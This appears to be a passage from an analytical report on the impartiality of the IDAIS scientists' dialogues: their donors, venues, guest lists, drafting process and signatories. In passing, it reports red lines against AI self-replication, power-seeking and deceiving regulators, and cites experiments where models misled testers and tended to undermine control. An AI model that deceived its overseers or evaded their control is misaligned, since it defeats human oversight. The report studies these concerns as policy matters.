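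Tallinn also has ties to several participants. He is on the board of the Future of Life Institute, according to its *Our people*, and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the Ditchley and Shanghai statements. In 2024 the committee that funded IDAIS gave $4 million, eight times what it gave IDAIS, to Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists two organizations close to SAIF, but not SAIF itself. The fund recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI, most of it on condition that other donors gave too, and $311,000 for the Oxford centre that later co-hosted the London meeting. One of that year's evaluators, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, signed the Shanghai statement. A small field with few donors will have such overlaps even if everyone behaves well, but approval from FAR.AI or the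 Oxford centre still can't count as an independent check on SAIF.

Almost all of this information comes from the donors. Private foundations have to list the grants they make. American charities of SAIF's type have to make their tax returns public, but they may withhold their donors' names, so a return could show how much SAIF raised and spent but not who else gave. The grant records don't show whether any donor sees the agenda in advance, who paid for the Beijing hotel where the second meeting took place, or what the Chinese co-hosts contributed. If the two Shanghai institutes covered most of the cost of their meeting, IDAIS depends less on Western money than the table suggests.

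### The donors and the 2023 guidance

Heide, Guest and Aird wrote a test under which a donor should have no strong party ties and no hawkish or dovish reputation. They cite Cyrus Eaton as an example of what can go wrong. He funded the Pugwash conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists on nuclear weapons, and his funding damaged their reputation in the United States because people thought he was biased towards communism.

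SAIF's donors seem to pass Guest and colleagues' test, though this is arguable. An American foundation can't back candidates for office, but the people behind it can, and Guest and colleagues don't say whose ties count. Tallinn's grants make him hard to call a hawk or a dove on China. The list that includes the IDAIS grant also includes $300,000 for the Center for AI Safety, for research relevant to the bureau that administers US export controls. In 2025 the fund recommended about $1 million for a technology and security centre at RAND, an American policy institute, and $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab. A Chinese official who noticed only the export-control grant might still consider him a hawk.

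Packard's 2026 grant raises a smaller issue because it came from a funding area called "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". That name sounds bland in Washington but may not in Beijing, where foreign money for democracy and rights has long been sensitive. There is no sign that anyone at IDAIS has objected to it.

Guest and colleagues want non-partisan money because a group that sees a dialogue as biased against it is less likely to take part or to heed the recommendations. That reasoning would also apply to a donor's beliefs about AI, which their test leaves out. For example, researchers who think talk of catastrophe is overblown could reasonably see a dialogue paid for largely by donors worried about AI catastrophe as biased against them.

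Guest and colleagues probably left this out because they treated catastrophic risk as the subject of the meeting, not as a disputable position, though they say that reasonable people can disagree about particular remedies. The think tank that published their guidance, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also draws on the same donors. Open Philanthropy recommended $828,049 for it, and Tallinn's fund recommended $183,000 in 2024 and $572,000 in 2025. The shared funding doesn't make the definition wrong, but the test came from people inside the field that these donors support, and an outsider might have written a stricter one.

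The narrower test is defensible because talks between two countries can collapse if one side suspects that the host is working for the other, and a donor's fear of runaway AI gives neither side cause for that suspicion. Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell can accept hospitality paid for by Tallinn on equal terms. This would not reassure a sceptic of AI risk, who would prefer to see Packard among the donors in the table, but Packard's grant fell by half in 2026.

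### Where the meetings take place

Three of the five meetings took place in Western Europe and two in China. None was in Singapore or Switzerland, which Guest and colleagues gave as examples of neutral ground because both have fairly good relations with the United States and China. They wanted a venue that doesn't seem to give either side symbolic control, so that people are more willing to come and speak freely. Britain and Italy are American allies, so a Chinese participant would have trouble seeing either as neutral.

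Besides neutrality, they mention wanting a comfortable venue with chances to socialize, good air connections and obtainable visas. Visa problems kept some scientists away from Pugwash. Meeting at Ditchley let the participants publish their statement just before the British government's summit. IDAIS has never met in the United States, which spares Chinese scientists an American visa application. One could describe the meetings as alternating between the two sides, with Europe hosting in place of the United States. Alternating can be as even-handed as meeting on neutral ground, but the split so far is three meetings to two.

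Where a meeting is held seems to affect who signs its statement. By a count of IDAIS's lists, people based in China made up 13 of the 24 signatories in Beijing, 15 of the 32 in Shanghai, 11 of the 31 in Venice and only four of about twenty at Ditchley. Part of the difference arises because co-hosts bring their own people, and five of the 15 in Shanghai belonged to the two host institutes. The series was also new and less known in China when it met at Ditchley. Even so, a Chinese reader who looked only at the European statements would see mainly Western signatories.

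Guest and colleagues pointed out that adding experts from third countries can make a dialogue feel skewed against China, because most of the other countries with leading AI experts are American allies. Singapore is one of the exceptions, and the head of its AI safety institute, Kwok-Yan Lam, signed the statements in both Beijing and Venice.

### Chinese founders, hosts and staff

The best answer to complaints about SAIF's Western base is that two of the four IDAIS founders work in China. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists Yao first among the founders, so the university can present IDAIS to its own readers as partly a Chinese initiative. SAIF staff have also met experts from Tsinghua's College of AI, where Yao is dean. How much this offsets the Western base depends on whether the Chinese founders can change the agenda or veto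 a guest, which outsiders can't see. If they only lend their names to other people's plans, their involvement makes the series look partly Chinese but gives them little control over it.

Chinese co-hosts give the meetings local standing but also bring a different kind of partiality. Guest and colleagues describe the Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted the second meeting, as a quasi-government organization that takes money from the central government and the city of Beijing and develops advanced AI models itself. A Chinese participant might feel that the academy's role balanced that of the Western organizers, but an American critic could question its funding just as a Chinese critic would question Tallinn's.

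SAIF's staff know China well. Before SAIF, Heide studied Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain. Earlier, according to SCAI, he worked for the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Trivium China and Sinolytics, researching how China governs data and technology. Saad Siddiqui has a master's degree from Tsinghua, according to SCAI's *Saad SIDDIQUI* (2025). Yawen Duan came from Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, where he led work on a framework for managing AI risk. Concordia published the framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the Shanghai co-hosts.

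Heide previously analysed China from outside, which helps an organizer avoid blunders but doesn't make him an insider in Wehr and Lederach's sense. Yawen Duan is closer to being one because he has worked with Chinese institutions on their own documents. SAIF appears to want more people like him. In its notice to MATS trainees, it asks for native or bilingual Chinese, knowledge of Chinese laboratories and their constraints, and existing professional contacts in Chinese or Western AI research. A Chinese guest may find such a team easier to trust, but an American security official could see the same contacts as a reason for caution.

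### Whether the university centres add distance

The Western university bodies behind IDAIS have been specialized centres, and their leaders are among the participants. Russell, of the Berkeley centre, signed each of the first four statements, and Robert Trager had signed three before his Oxford centre co-hosted the London meeting. Siddiqui was an affiliate of Trager's centre while he worked for SAIF. The centres may therefore be less independent of the cause of AI safety than a university seems to be, since a university has many other interests and its tenured professors keep their posts whatever they conclude about AI.

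The Oxford centre's position on AI risk is close to SAIF's. In its March newsletter, AIGI (2025) argued that the government summits on AI should stay focused on advanced systems, because no other forum dealt with them specifically, and that a separate track could take up broader questions of public interest. Guest and colleagues made a similar case for keeping the agenda of dialogues narrow. Co-hosting with Oxford gives SAIF academic standing, but it does not bring in a partner with different priorities.

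Its position between the two countries is harder to determine. According to the same newsletter, the centre advised the US government on its AI Action Plan, proposing to strengthen American leadership by investing in infrastructure and computing power and by managing access to strategic AI capabilities. The newsletter also reports the Paris launch of a study of AI safety as a global public good, which the centre produced with Tsinghua, Concordia AI and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Henry de Zoete, one of the centre's senior advisers, was the British prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024.

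Wanting America to lead in AI is compatible with wanting both countries to cooperate on safety. But a Chinese official who knew only about the Oxford centre's advice to Washington could think the centre was on America's side, and an American official who knew only about the Paris study could think it too close to Beijing. Both reactions are speculative, and neither would be fair to the centre's work as a whole.

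A university host would add more distance from the statements if its director did not sign them. Trager could have signed in London as a guest of another institution, or co-hosted and left the statement to the participants. Either choice would have given a sceptic one organizer who had endorsed neither the earlier statements nor the new one.

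## How the organizers' view of risk enters the agenda, the guest list and the statement

A convener's opinions about AI matter most when someone chooses the subject, invites the guests and drafts the statement. The Beijing meeting of March 2024 is the easiest to follow because its organizers published an outline of the two days. They have not published their criteria for choosing guests. The closest substitute is guidance that Fynn Heide wrote with two colleagues about four months earlier, which describes what he then considered good practice rather than what SAIF did.

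### Choosing a subject and the people to discuss it

Guest and colleagues wrote mainly for dialogues about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Misalignment is the usual explanation of how people might lose control of AI. They left misuse to other dialogues. They argued for a narrow subject because time is short, but said less about why that subject should be misalignment. They came closest to giving a reason when they remarked that accidents get too little attention compared with the benefits of AI and the strategic contest over it, partly because arguments about accidents can sound speculative.

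Advice on choosing guests for these dialogues has been adapted from Track II handbooks. According to this advice, a good participant sees the problem realistically, understands how hard it may be to solve, wants to solve it and keeps to the rules of the meeting. In a border dispute these criteria favour neither side, because nobody doubts that there is a dispute. But researchers disagree about whether runaway AI is a serious problem, so here the criteria favour people who believe it is, as well as people with a suitable temperament. A computer scientist who considers the idea science fiction won't want to solve it, and an organizer who fears it will probably think her view is unrealistic.

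Guest and colleagues also recommended inviting people with diverse views of the other countries, so that the participants would not be all hawks or all doves. They did not recommend seeking diverse views of AI risk, and their test for donors did not cover beliefs about AI either.

Fear of leaks narrows the agenda further. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the think tank that published the guidance, lists subjects, including red lines, that Americans and Chinese can discuss without spreading dangerous know-how or revealing how capable their own systems are. The brief recommends sharing technical details of tests only for capabilities that could help a misaligned system evade oversight. For other capabilities, it recommends discussing only how to govern the tests. This seems sensible, since the details of a test for bioweapons skills are themselves sensitive. But it gives a convener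 a reason to prefer loss of control as a subject for scientists, whichever risk the convener fears most.

### From discussion to text

Facilitators can point out that people are talking past each other, or comment on how the meeting is going, without having a view about AI. Guest and colleagues cite a case where Peter Jones broke a deadlock by telling two groups that each thought its own side's politics messy and the other's orderly. But Guest and colleagues also want facilitators to supply technical findings and policy ideas that some participants may not know, and someone has to choose which ones. A facilitator who describes an experiment in which a model deceived its testers, but leaves out a good criticism of the experiment, influences the participants without saying anything false.

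The guidance lists policies that organizers might present: licences for training the most advanced models, safety tests before release and tracking of large computing clusters. In their statement, the Ditchley participants recommended very similar measures: compulsory registration of powerful models, independent audits and government monitoring of large data centres. Both documents are dated 31 October 2023, and Heide worked on the guidance and signed the statement. The similarity is more likely to come from organizers and guests having read the same proposals than from Heide's influence on the guests. The policies in the guidance came largely from two papers that many leading figures in the field had co-authored, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell would probably have known about them without a facilitator.

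Guest and colleagues also wanted participants to feel they were "co-creating". They said organizers could bring proposals but had to let participants shape the result, and should not assume those proposals were desirable. If SAIF follows this advice, it largely meets Jones's rule that third parties should not supply solutions.

The outline of the Beijing meeting doesn't settle whether the organizers' view of risk influenced the agenda, the guest list or the statement. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), participants spent the first day discussing risks, research and regulation and ended with a statement, and on the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The statement runs to about 600 words and includes five red lines, a registration scheme, international audits and a spending target.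 Two dozen people seldom write such a text from scratch in a day, so somebody probably brought a draft. Parts of it came from the Ditchley meeting, including the demand that developers spend a third of their AI research budget on safety. The four founders and the organizers attended both meetings, so any of them could have brought the text to Beijing. Nobody has said publicly who drafted the statement, though knowing that would be more useful for judging SAIF's impartiality than knowing who chaired the sessions.

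Some people may also sign without having taken part in the discussion. IDAIS says that the first day's sessions in Venice became the basis of the statement, and that Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined on the second day with a group of policymakers. She signed the statement.

### The five statements in order

In the text that the Center for Human-Compatible AI published, the Ditchley signatories warned first about misuse. They said that people could easily bypass the safety filters on existing models and that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They then warned of the "serious risk" that future systems escape human control, and added that even well-aligned AI could destabilize existing institutions. They asked for red lines but did not specify them.

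The Beijing participants supplied five. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
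- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

The lines on copying, power and deception concern loss of control, and the line on weapons concerns misuse. The line on cyberattacks could cover either, since a criminal might instruct a system to attack or the system might attack without instructions.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), written by participants in Venice, mentions loss of control and malicious use in a single sentence and then deals almost entirely with institutions. It proposes an international body to bring national safety authorities together, and independent research into ways of verifying what developers and states claim. Developers of the most capable models would also have to make a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design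 is safe. Futurism, a technology news site, found the statement strong on remedies but rather vague about the risks. This vagueness may have helped to get it signed, because people afraid of terrorists and people afraid of runaway systems can both want a body that registers models and collects incident reports.

Loss of control became the main concern in Shanghai. The participants declared that some AI systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. They called for safety assurance from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems that are safe by design. They did not drop misuse altogether. The Chinese news report *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (古, 2025) mentions criminals using superhuman systems alongside systems escaping control.

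Nine months later, in London, the participants devoted nearly the whole statement to "malicious, non-state actors". Tsinghua AIR's copy lists priorities for cyberattacks and, separately, for biological misuse. The lists include pre-release testing under a legal compact rather than voluntary promises, early access for network defenders, and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. The statement mentions loss of control only in one clause of the last paragraph.

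In the English version of the London statement, the signatories say that trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake. The official Chinese version gives the figures as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference is probably a translation error, and it has no obvious political purpose.

It does suggest that nobody compared the two texts closely before the participants put their names to them.

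### Why London took up misuse

The signatories' own explanation for putting cyberattacks first is that AI had become much better at hacking, and it is a good one. They wrote that the most advanced systems do coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks, and can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They expected groups with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

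It explains the biological half less well. In July 2025, the month IDAIS met in Shanghai and discussed deception, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, warned in its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) that AI could "raise the ceiling" on the harm people do with biology, a phrase close to one in the London text. The founders were also still worried about control. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports that in September 2026, five months after London, Bengio still called AI systems with unintended goals a harder problem than cybersecurity.

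The organizers may have been following governments when they left loss of control out of the London text. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, describes a 2026 report that found policymakers in very different political systems worrying about the same few dangers, with cyberattacks first and biological and chemical weapons second. But Chinese officials have publicly raised loss of control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations telling the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superhuman AI, has a motive to collect such remarks, but the ambassador did make them. If a government's priorities explain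 the omission, they are more likely to be Washington's, since the second Trump administration has avoided even the word "safety". The official dialogue that Hiscott and Hendrycks describe began only in September 2026, so the London meeting could have helped prepare for it but could not have copied its agenda.

The remaining possibility is that the organizers wanted topics that were easier to agree on. SAIF's Saad Siddiqui co-led a study to identify such topics, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024, his team collected 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They labelled 430 passages by the risk or kind of governance discussed. Two of the researchers then independently rated the two countries' agreement on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and discussed any ratings that differed.

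They found strong agreement on only two risks, unreliable systems and users not knowing enough about the systems they deal with. They rated agreement on dangerous capabilities as moderate, but it varied widely between capabilities and was fairly strong on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In Chinese documents they found some concern about self-replication and evading human oversight, and in American ones they found far more. They suggested that the two governments discuss keeping advanced AI away from non-state actors, whom both countries have reason to fear.

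The comparison is uneven because companies supplied 48% of the Chinese passages, while 85% of the American ones came from the executive branch. Many of the American passages came from an order by President Biden that Donald Trump has since revoked. Some of the differences between the countries may therefore be differences between companies and governments. The researchers acknowledge that they relied heavily on the order, and that the topics on which the two countries agree are not always those where dialogue would do the most good.

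Still, the study doesn't support the idea that SAIF chooses subjects simply by looking for agreement. If it did, IDAIS would have held a meeting on reliability and transparency, and it never has. A month after the researchers presented the paper, IDAIS met in Shanghai to discuss deception and control, subjects in which the study had found much less Chinese interest. The paper suggested yet another topic for scientists' dialogues such as IDAIS, using AI to make AI safer.

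The London statement's restriction to non-state actors is a stronger sign that the participants wanted a less contentious subject. States have the same hacking tools and more, so new capabilities cannot explain why the statement leaves them out. When Bengio gave Transformer, an AI news site, an example of AI in cyberattacks, he cited one allegedly carried out by a Chinese state-sponsored group. A statement about such attacks would have led the participants to accuse each other's governments. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* shows that a separate American–Chinese dialogue, run by Brookings and Tsinghua, also took up misuse by non-state actors, so the subject does not appeal only to people who fear runaway AI.

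The new capabilities probably put cyberattacks on the agenda, and the wish for common ground probably kept governments out of the text. Loss of control may have received little space partly because IDAIS had devoted its previous meeting to it. None of the organizers has publicly explained the choice. The London meeting is evidence against the suspicion that SAIF steers every meeting towards loss of control, but weaker evidence against the suspicion that it steers them all towards catastrophic risks.

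### Who signed

IDAIS lists the signatories of the first four statements with their employers. In the table, "organizers" means people who worked for SAIF and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, who sits on SAIF's board. Heide counts as an organizer at Ditchley, although SAIF did not exist yet. The lower rows regroup the other signatories by the first current employer listed for each.

| Signatories | Ditchley | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai |
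|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| Organizers | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Others in China | 4 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| Others in the United States | 5 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Others in Canada | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Others elsewhere | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| **Employers of the others** | | | | |
| University or research institute | 15 | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| Company | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Non-profit or think tank | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
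| Government, international or standards body | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| None listed | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The counts could be off by one or two. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the same 19 names for Ditchley at the time, but *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a FAR.AI page, also lists SAIF's Conor McGurk as a signatory at Ditchley and in Beijing, and Zhang Ya-Qin and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song as signatories in Venice. People without a listed employer appear under the country where they are known to work. Some of the "research institutes" are also close to the Chinese state. For example, two of the Shanghai signatories came from an academy under the industry ministry.

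Although the convener is Western, people in China outnumbered people in the United States at the dialogues in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Counting all the organizers as American would make Venice a tie, but China would still lead at the other two. Company staff are also mostly Chinese. Six people from Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Zhipu AI, have signed at least one statement, while Sam Bowman of Anthropic is the only signatory from an American company. No one signed as an employee of OpenAI, Google or Meta.

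However, many names recur from list to list. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed an earlier statement. Guest and colleagues saw advantages in bringing people back, because returning participants know each other and the rules. But people who found an earlier text alarmist are unlikely to return, so each statement partly affects who signs the next.

Three of the 32 Shanghai signatories worked for SAIF, and a fourth, Gleave, was also an organizer. Another five came from the two Shanghai host institutes, so nine signatories (28%) belonged to a body that ran the meeting or helped run it.

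Jones wants third parties to be open about their views, and signing the statement is about as open as an organizer can be. Without the organizers' four names, the Shanghai list would also still have 28, including every famous one. But when organizers sign, they leave no neutral party to vouch for the process. A guest who thinks the draft went too far has to complain to people who want to sign it and who will decide whether to invite him next time. An outsider who asks whether the text really came from the participants has to take the word of people who were participants themselves.

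A reader who saw only the list of signatories from Ditchley would not have known that Heide was one of the organizers. He signed as a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, although the press release names him as the contact for IDAIS, at a FAR.AI address.

### What agreement among guests is worth

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who signed the statement in Beijing, reported "remarkable agreement" there about safety and red lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. That agreement is less remarkable if few of the participants were likely to disagree.

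Suppose an organizer has 30 places at a meeting and gives them to researchers who are keen to reduce extreme risks. In a field of 1,000 researchers, she would fill the room and get 30 signatures whether 900 of them were keen or only 100. Readers therefore can't tell from the statement how many researchers in the field are keen. A larger meeting wouldn't help unless it had more places than there were keen researchers.

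The statement does show that these 30 people were willing to sign, which is useful to know if they are prominent enough. Before 2023 an American official could have doubted that any eminent Chinese computer scientist shared Bengio's worries, and Andrew Yao's signature showed that at least one did. Guest and colleagues gave this as a reason to publish anything at all. They hoped that if each country knew that the other's experts were concerned, neither would neglect safety on the assumption that its rival was doing so. This also helps make sense of Ord's remark. The organizers appear to have chosen people partly for their interest in the risk, but not for agreeing with their counterparts from the other country, and the two groups might not have agreed.

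Defenders of such guest lists usually argue that people attend a dialogue to work on a problem, not to represent the range of opinion, and that a group drafting procedures for an AI emergency gets little from a member who thinks the emergency impossible. Similarly, a conference on earthquake-proof building need not reserve seats for people who doubt that the city will have an earthquake. I find this argument convincing for the private part of the meeting, with one reservation.

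However, some of the questions are about evidence. The Shanghai participants based their statement on experiments in which AI systems misled their testers, and a well-informed skeptic is good at finding out whether such a system was showing a real tendency or reacting to an artificial test.

The defence is weaker for how the statements are presented and used after publication. IDAIS headed its Venice announcement with "Western and Chinese scientists", as if the signatories spoke for both groups. ITU cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements as examples of building common ground and adds that such texts have informed official negotiations. Officials are then using a working group's text as evidence of what scientists think, but it can't be evidence of that because of how the guests were chosen.

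Consultations with wider participation produce more mixed priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a United Nations consultation that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first, which gives SAIF's priorities some support, although "safety" there covers far more than catastrophe. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI.

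The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, dealt with the same problem in one sentence. At a meeting in Athens, it collected proposals for red lines on subjects ranging from children's safety to autonomous weapons and human rights. Its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) states that the proposals "do not represent full consensus among participants" but had gathered notable support. IDAIS could add a similar note on how it chose its guests and whether anyone declined to sign.

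There is no public record of SAIF inviting a sceptic, or of a sceptic refusing an invitation or attending and dissenting. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover, is on none of the four lists. He may not have been invited, or he may not have wanted to go. The closest case to a visible abstention is that of Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the Shanghai meeting. IDAIS names him among the prominent people there, and two of his researchers signed the statement, but he is not listed as a signatory. He might have objected to the text, preferred not to sign public appeals as the head of a state-backed laboratory, or simply been left off the list.

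## How Chinese scientists, scholars and officials read the organizers

Prominent Chinese participants give speeches about AI risk, but conference guests seldom discuss the organizers in public unless something has gone wrong. Most of the evidence about their opinion of SAIF is therefore indirect, such as which participants returned and how Chinese institutions described the meetings afterwards.

### The participants and their institutions

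Andrew Yao describes the danger in terms as strong as any that SAIF uses. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he said that people had suddenly found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes this speech and mentions a public letter in which Xi Jinping praised Yao's scientific work. A scientist of that standing doesn't need an American charity to give him a platform, so he presumably thinks the dialogues are worth his time. But because he agrees with SAIF about the danger, his experience is weak evidence of how SAIF would treat a guest who disagreed.

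Zhang Ya-Qin, the other Chinese founder, has worked with Yoshua Bengio outside IDAIS, as a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that Bengio led at the British government's request. Zhang may come to IDAIS because he trusts Bengio, whatever he thinks of the staff.

Xue Lan and Fu Ying are closer to the government. Xue directs an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He signed two of the first three statements and then the one in Shanghai. Fu, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, also signed in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter about that month's World AI Conference. Both have probably dealt with more foreigners who had an agenda than most computer scientists have, and both would have something to lose if Beijing came to see IDAIS as an American project. Xue has signed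 repeatedly, which suggests that he, at least, has not found taking part embarrassing.

Accepting an invitation from SAIF doesn't show that Xue considers it impartial, because he also accepts invitations from hosts who have plainly taken a position. At the end of April 2026, he spoke on Capitol Hill at an event whose title made the host's view clear, "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation". Senator Bernie Sanders chaired it and Max Tegmark also spoke, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

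Chinese accounts of the IDAIS meetings give SAIF a small role. Tsinghua University named SAIF and the Oxford centre as co-hosts of the London meeting, but wrote that the scientists and governance experts drafted the statement over the three days. Concordia AI's report on the Shanghai meeting says that top computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada lead the series, and doesn't mention SAIF. Jin's article for Yicai presents the Shanghai statement as a product of the World AI Conference, which opened the day after the IDAIS meeting ended.

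These writers may see SAIF as a secretariat that handles rooms and travel, and so take no interest in its opinions. Or perhaps a text looks better in China as the work of scientists than as the work of an American non-profit. Tsinghua and Concordia AI had a reason to prefer presenting it as the scientists' work, since people from both were among the signatories. A Chinese reader who knew IDAIS only from these reports would have had very little basis for judging SAIF.

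Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua security centre that Fu Ying leads, comes closer to assessing IDAIS. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) names it as one of the places where experts already discuss the technical side of AI misuse by criminals and terrorists, and concludes that the main obstacles to progress are political. She doesn't object to who runs IDAIS or to its view of the risk, which is consistent with seeing it as an ordinary expert meeting. But Fu had signed an IDAIS statement, so Xiao was unlikely to criticise it publicly.

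Xiao worries instead about the safety of the people who attend such meetings. She writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet. She wants venues, online or in third countries, where they can disagree openly without fearing that attendance will make later travel harder or cause trouble for their employers. This is a weaker requirement than the neutral ground that Guest and colleagues recommended, and London and Venice could meet it.

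### Concern with Chinese roots

Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party documents, Singer and colleagues found concern about catastrophic AI risks among Chinese technical experts by the late 2010s. In 2019 Fu Ying led work on a set of principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. All of this preceded the Ditchley meeting in 2023, which makes it hard to argue that SAIF's Chinese partners are just repeating a fear of runaway AI that their Western hosts taught them.

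These documents are weaker evidence than they look, because "control" can mean several things. Singer and colleagues say the government's immediate priority in those years was "content security", which meant preventing AI from producing material that would disturb the information environment the Party manages. An official who demanded human control in 2021 may have been thinking of chatbots producing such material. The scientists' own words are clearer. In July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction. MIRI also quotes him as saying a superintelligence would see people as people see ants.

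Singer and colleagues also give foreign contacts much of the credit. In May 2023, Zeng and other prominent Chinese figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction from AI. The Center is a non-profit in San Francisco. China then joined the British summit at Bletchley Park. According to Singer and colleagues, the presence of leading Chinese figures in such forums helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, though it still ranked below economic growth. At a Beijing Academy of AI conference in June 2024, Tegmark's remarks prompted several Chinese panellists to say they wanted China to have its own AI safety institute.

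The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions, made its debut in Paris in February 2025. Singer and colleagues think the government backs it mainly because China wants a place in the international discussion, and less because its leaders fear AI. They describe the founders as people who were already worried about AI and used foreign events to gain a hearing at home. If they are right, a Chinese scientist could value IDAIS for the standing it gives him in Beijing without having a view on whether SAIF is fair.

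Oliver Guest, one of the three authors, wrote the 2023 guidance for organizers with Fynn Heide, so this account of Chinese concern isn't fully independent of SAIF. However, the 2019 and 2021 documents exist regardless of who cites them.

CnAISDA also gives SAIF's Chinese partners more leverage with SAIF. Xue's institute and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted CnAISDA's Paris launch, and Yao's institute co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai five months later. At the World AI Conference that month, an official of China's main economic planning agency said the founding institutions had set CnAISDA up with government support. Yao and Xue now have a recognized platform of their own, so they could stop lending SAIF their names if it treated them badly. That gives SAIF more reason to fear losing future work, and in Kydd's model of repeated mediation this fear can keep a mediator honest.

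The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first, which hints at a difference in priorities. Unlike IDAIS, the association includes an industrial research body under the industry ministry, which Singer and colleagues suggest may have joined to represent the development side.

### Dong Ting on the power to define risk

Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua, argues that countries now compete over the definition of AI risk itself. This argument would count against any organizer with a fixed idea of the danger. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an essay for the state newspaper China Daily, is trying to explain why a possible threat to everyone's survival doesn't unite countries. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI might soon surpass people and threaten their survival,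 and the scientists and policymakers in the audience nodded. Dong observes that experts agree on the risks and sign declarations at one conference after another, and then their countries go back to competing.

The argument depends on a contrast with older dangers. A nuclear weapon has a blast and fallout that anyone can measure, and climate change has measurable indicators. Nobody can convince everyone whether the worst danger from AI is mass unemployment, discrimination by algorithms, a takeover by superintelligent machines or something that no one has thought of yet. People therefore have room to choose the danger that suits them, and the choice affects which technologies develop and which industries get ahead. Dong gives examples from countries and companies:

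| Who | What they emphasize | What they gain, on Dong's account |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Existential risks" from the most advanced models | American technology giants become both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it |
| Europe | Ethics and "trustworthy AI" | Europe extends its experience of regulating data to AI |
| China | AI safety as a "global public good" | China challenges Western dominance and supports governance by many powers |
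| OpenAI | Alignment with human goals | The company draws attention to its research strengths, as well as to a real technical problem |
| Anthropic | "Constitutional AI", its method of training models on written principles | The company promotes a field in which it claims special expertise |

Professions do the same, with computer scientists warning of technical catastrophe and economists of job-market upheaval. Dong concludes that people now settle on a story about risk and then look for technical threats to fit it. Whoever gets others to accept a definition of risk as unquestioned "scientific consensus" has the most power.

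IDAIS closely fits parts of this description. Hinton signed its Shanghai statement just before giving the speech Dong mentions, and IDAIS calls its texts consensus statements. But Dong writes about countries, companies and professions and names no organizer of dialogues, so applying the argument to SAIF is an inference.

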